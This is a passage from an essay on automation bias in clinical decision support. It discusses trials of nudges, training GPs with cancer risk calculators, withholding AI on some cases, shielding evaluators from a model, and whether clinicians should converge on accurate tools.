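Warnings can also make people reject good advice. That didn't happen in the first experiment, where all three groups did about equally well on the other samples, but those were so easy that nobody needed the AI. Vicente and Matute cite a study in which people who read a warning about bias trusted a model less even though it was fair. They want warnings to match a model's actual accuracy. Their participants read the warning once, minutes before the task, whereas a clinician might click past the same message for years.

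### A traffic light on each recommendation

A nudge steers people through a small change in how a choice is presented, without forbidding anything. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians who had received training in AI. Each physician judged six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six.

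In the trial, one group of physicians received a nudge made up of two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, shown to give them a realistic expectation. The second was specific to each case and combined a numerical rating of the recommendation's accuracy with a coloured traffic light. The researchers derived it by averaging ratings from three language models of different families. The control group saw only the recommendations. Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

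This is a useful gain, but a clinic would see the same gain only if recommendations were wrong half the time. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points on each. A tool that is wrong for 10% of patients would then give an average gain of about 1.5 points.

The traffic light directs the physician's attention to particular cases, which a general warning can't do. Its weakness is that it moves the checking from the clinician to other models. If all three raters make the same mistake as the first model, the light will be green and the physician will have more reason to accept a wrong answer. A physician could also get into the habit of thinking hard only when the light is red, much as an endoscopist may wait for a marker on the screen. Qazi and colleagues tested physicians with the recommendations available, so the result concerns reliance and doesn't show what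 the physicians would do without them.

### Teaching with a risk calculator

Clinicians could also practise with a risk calculator away from patients and consult it less during appointments. Kostopoulou and colleagues proposed this for new GPs. It would fit the way GPs already work, because few use the calculators with patients. *Ethical and legal implications of implementing risk algorithms for early detection* (Brigden, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) reports that cancer risk tools remain underused in England, although most GPs' computer systems include them. Participants in the paper's workshop thought clinicians needed training in how such tools supplement medical decisions without replacing them.

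Earlier evidence suggests that several short sessions would work better than one long one, because GPs improved mostly overnight. The medical students who learned to rank patients by risk saw 173 practice cases, which would take about 17 sessions of ten cases. The cases should combine findings in many different ways, or GPs may learn to match the algorithm's figures without learning how much weight it gives each finding.

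Clinicians who learned only from a calculator's estimates would learn its mistakes too, so each training case should also show how many similar patients had the disease. Suppose a GP estimates a patient's risk of cancer at 20 in 100. The screen then shows the calculator's estimate, 4 in 100, and that 40 of 500 past patients with similar findings, or 8 in 100, had cancer. The GP learns that 20 was much too high and that the calculator's estimate is too low for patients like this one. If the record covered only 50 such patients, four of them with cancer, the true risk could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 19 in 100, and the GP could not tell whether the calculator was wrong. Teachers could therefore use this method only for fairly common combinations of findings.

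The sessions should also ask GPs whether they would refer the patient. Physicians in the sore throat study got better at estimating the risk of infection but prescribed as many antibiotics as before. A GP who writes down both a risk estimate and a referral decision can see when the decision differs from what the guideline recommends at that risk.

Nobody seems to have tested this whole design. A study of trainees diagnosing acute abdominal pain, the condition that the Leeds computer diagnosed, gives some support for combining AI with other sources. Wang and Fang (2026), in *AI-assisted vs. textbook-based vs. blended learning for acute abdomen diagnosis*, examined 720 diagnoses by 72 interns in a Chinese emergency department. Interns who relied on textbooks were right 73.0% of the time, those who relied on language models 82.4%, and those who combined the two 87.1%.

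The interns chose their own way of learning, and those who chose the combination had scored higher before the rotation began (76.5 out of 100, against 68.2 for the textbook group). Wang and Fang matched interns with similar backgrounds to allow for this. The combination still did better, at 88.5% against 76.2%, but the advantage of AI alone over textbooks shrank to a difference that could be due to chance. The interns also used their sources to support decisions during the rotation, so the figures partly measure the help they had at the time. The study didn't test how they performed without that help.

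### Setting some cases aside

A department can have clinicians judge some patients, for example one in 20, without the algorithm. This gives clinicians regular practice and lets the department track how well they judge patients on their own. There is better evidence for using these cases to measure skill than for using them as practice.

The Polish endoscopists worked without the AI on some days throughout the study. Researchers could see a fall in their unaided detection only because of those days, but if the fall was real, those days did not prevent it. Practice before the tool arrives may not protect people either, since it did not protect Vicente and Matute's volunteers in 2023.

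Judging cases unaided might still help if clinicians found out afterwards how they had done. The endoscopists got no such feedback when they missed a growth, because a missed growth doesn't appear in that day's record. A GP who judged past patients with known outcomes would get feedback on every case.

Withholding a good tool also harms some patients. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), clinicians with a language model included the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of difficult kidney cases, compared with 37.2% for clinicians without one. If a department saw 1,000 such patients a year and withheld the tool from one in 20, the right diagnosis would be missing from the clinician's top three for about ten more patients.

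The harm may be smaller than that suggests, because better decisions don't always lead to better health. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes a large trial in which clinicians made better decisions with the tool, but patients' short-term outcomes did not change significantly.

Departments can reduce the harm further. If a decision can wait a few hours, a colleague can run the algorithm on the unaided cases at the end of the day and call back any patient whose result is worrying. If it can't, as in a colonoscopy, clinicians can practise without the tool on recordings of past patients. This takes time, but they can still use the tool for their current patients.

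Clinicians can also keep working unaided if patients are divided between them and the AI, as Agarwal and colleagues suggested for chest X-rays. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that at the meeting Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School, who worked on the X-ray experiment, proposed a version in which clinicians would see the AI's opinion only when they were unsure. In the researchers' data, AI helped most when the clinician was uncertain and the AI was confident, and it did harm when the AI was uncertain.

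Under this plan, clinicians would judge many patients without seeing an output, but they would lose the routine cases from which trainees learn what normal looks like. The plan also depends on clinicians knowing when they are unsure, and someone who has picked up a mistake from the algorithm will feel confident about it.

### Keeping some clinicians away from the model

The SickKids team advises limiting a model's influence on its users. This matters most for clinicians who label the model's test cases, review its odd results or sit on the panel whose opinion is treated as the correct answer, because their judgement is used to decide whether the model is right. If they learned that judgement from the model, their agreement with it is weak evidence that it is right.

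A hospital could divide the work. During a silent trial, an engineer or statistician who does not treat patients would compare the model's output with surgical findings. Clinicians would label scans without seeing any prediction, and a different group would use the model once it went live. Small specialties may have too few people for this and would need to borrow evaluators from another hospital.

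No trial has tested this practice, but the tissue experiments show why it should work for obvious errors. Nearly all of the AI's mistakes would have stood out to people who had never used it.

Evaluators who are shielded from the model don't learn anything from it. If exposure to the kidney model did help Mandy Rickard spare 22 in every 100 children a needless scan, shielding Rickard from it would have meant 22 more needless scans per 100 children until the evaluation ended. A hospital can justify that for the few months of a silent trial, and for a small group of evaluators afterwards, but it would be hard to justify for every clinician indefinitely.

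### Should clinicians converge on a good tool?

People who welcome convergence argue that the algorithm is usually more accurate than clinicians, so a GP who absorbs its figures becomes more accurate too. Pálfi and colleagues think QCancer is usually more accurate in this way. In the kidney trial, GPT-5 alone listed the right diagnosis in 77.1% of cases, well above the rate for clinicians who were using a model. According to epocrates, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues think AI alone will probably soon do better than physicians, even physicians who use AI, at five basic cognitive tasks in medicine. They make this case in an August 2026 *JAMA* article. If they are right, clinicians will have less need to learn those tasks from an algorithm.

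People who want clinicians to keep a separate judgement care more about whether the clinician and the algorithm make different mistakes. Analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which found that people and AI models err differently and that combining them gave the most accurate open-ended diagnoses. This advantage shrinks as clinicians' judgements converge with the algorithm's, which is why convergence made the best possible team slightly worse in the earlier variance example.

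The two sides can both be right, because they are mostly thinking of different tasks. The argument for convergence is stronger when a GP estimates the risk of cancer from symptoms in the patient's record. In the experiments, GPs badly overestimated this risk, and they see too few such patients to notice when the calculator is wrong. Its developers can notice by following up thousands of patients, so the safeguard for this task is to check the calculator regularly against outcomes. Without those checks, the argument for convergence is much weaker.

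The case for separate judgement is stronger when a model reads an image that the clinician can also see. A change in image format can suddenly ruin a model's output, as it did for the kidney model in its silent trial, and a clinician who can still read the scan may see that something is wrong with a single patient's result. The case is also stronger for evaluators and panels, and for difficult diagnoses with many possible answers, where a second person may think of a disease that the model left out.

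Orson Xu, who was lead author on the skin study, says in MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the people who could benefit most from AI are often the ones it misleads most easily. In that study, medical students deferred to the AI more than physicians did. Trainees therefore have the most to gain from moving toward a good tool's estimates but are the least able to recognise a bad tool. Training that shows real outcomes beside the algorithm's estimates would suit them better than using the tool alone or banning it.

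Many clinicians could also learn the algorithm's weights while still using their own information about a patient. The CanPredict calculator, for example, estimates the ten-year risk of cancer of the oesophagus from GPs' records, but its developers left people with a family history of relevant disease out of their analysis. A GP can adopt its weights for smoking and acid reflux medicines, but should still judge the risk separately for a patient whose father had the disease.

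An exercise would help clinicians practise this. Before opening the calculator for each patient, the GP writes down the figure they expect it to give and the figure they believe, with a reason for any difference. Suppose the GP expects 4 but believes 8 because this patient almost never complains. If the calculator gives 4, the GP has predicted it correctly and still has a reason to believe 8. If the GP can't say why they believe 8, the calculator's figure is probably better.
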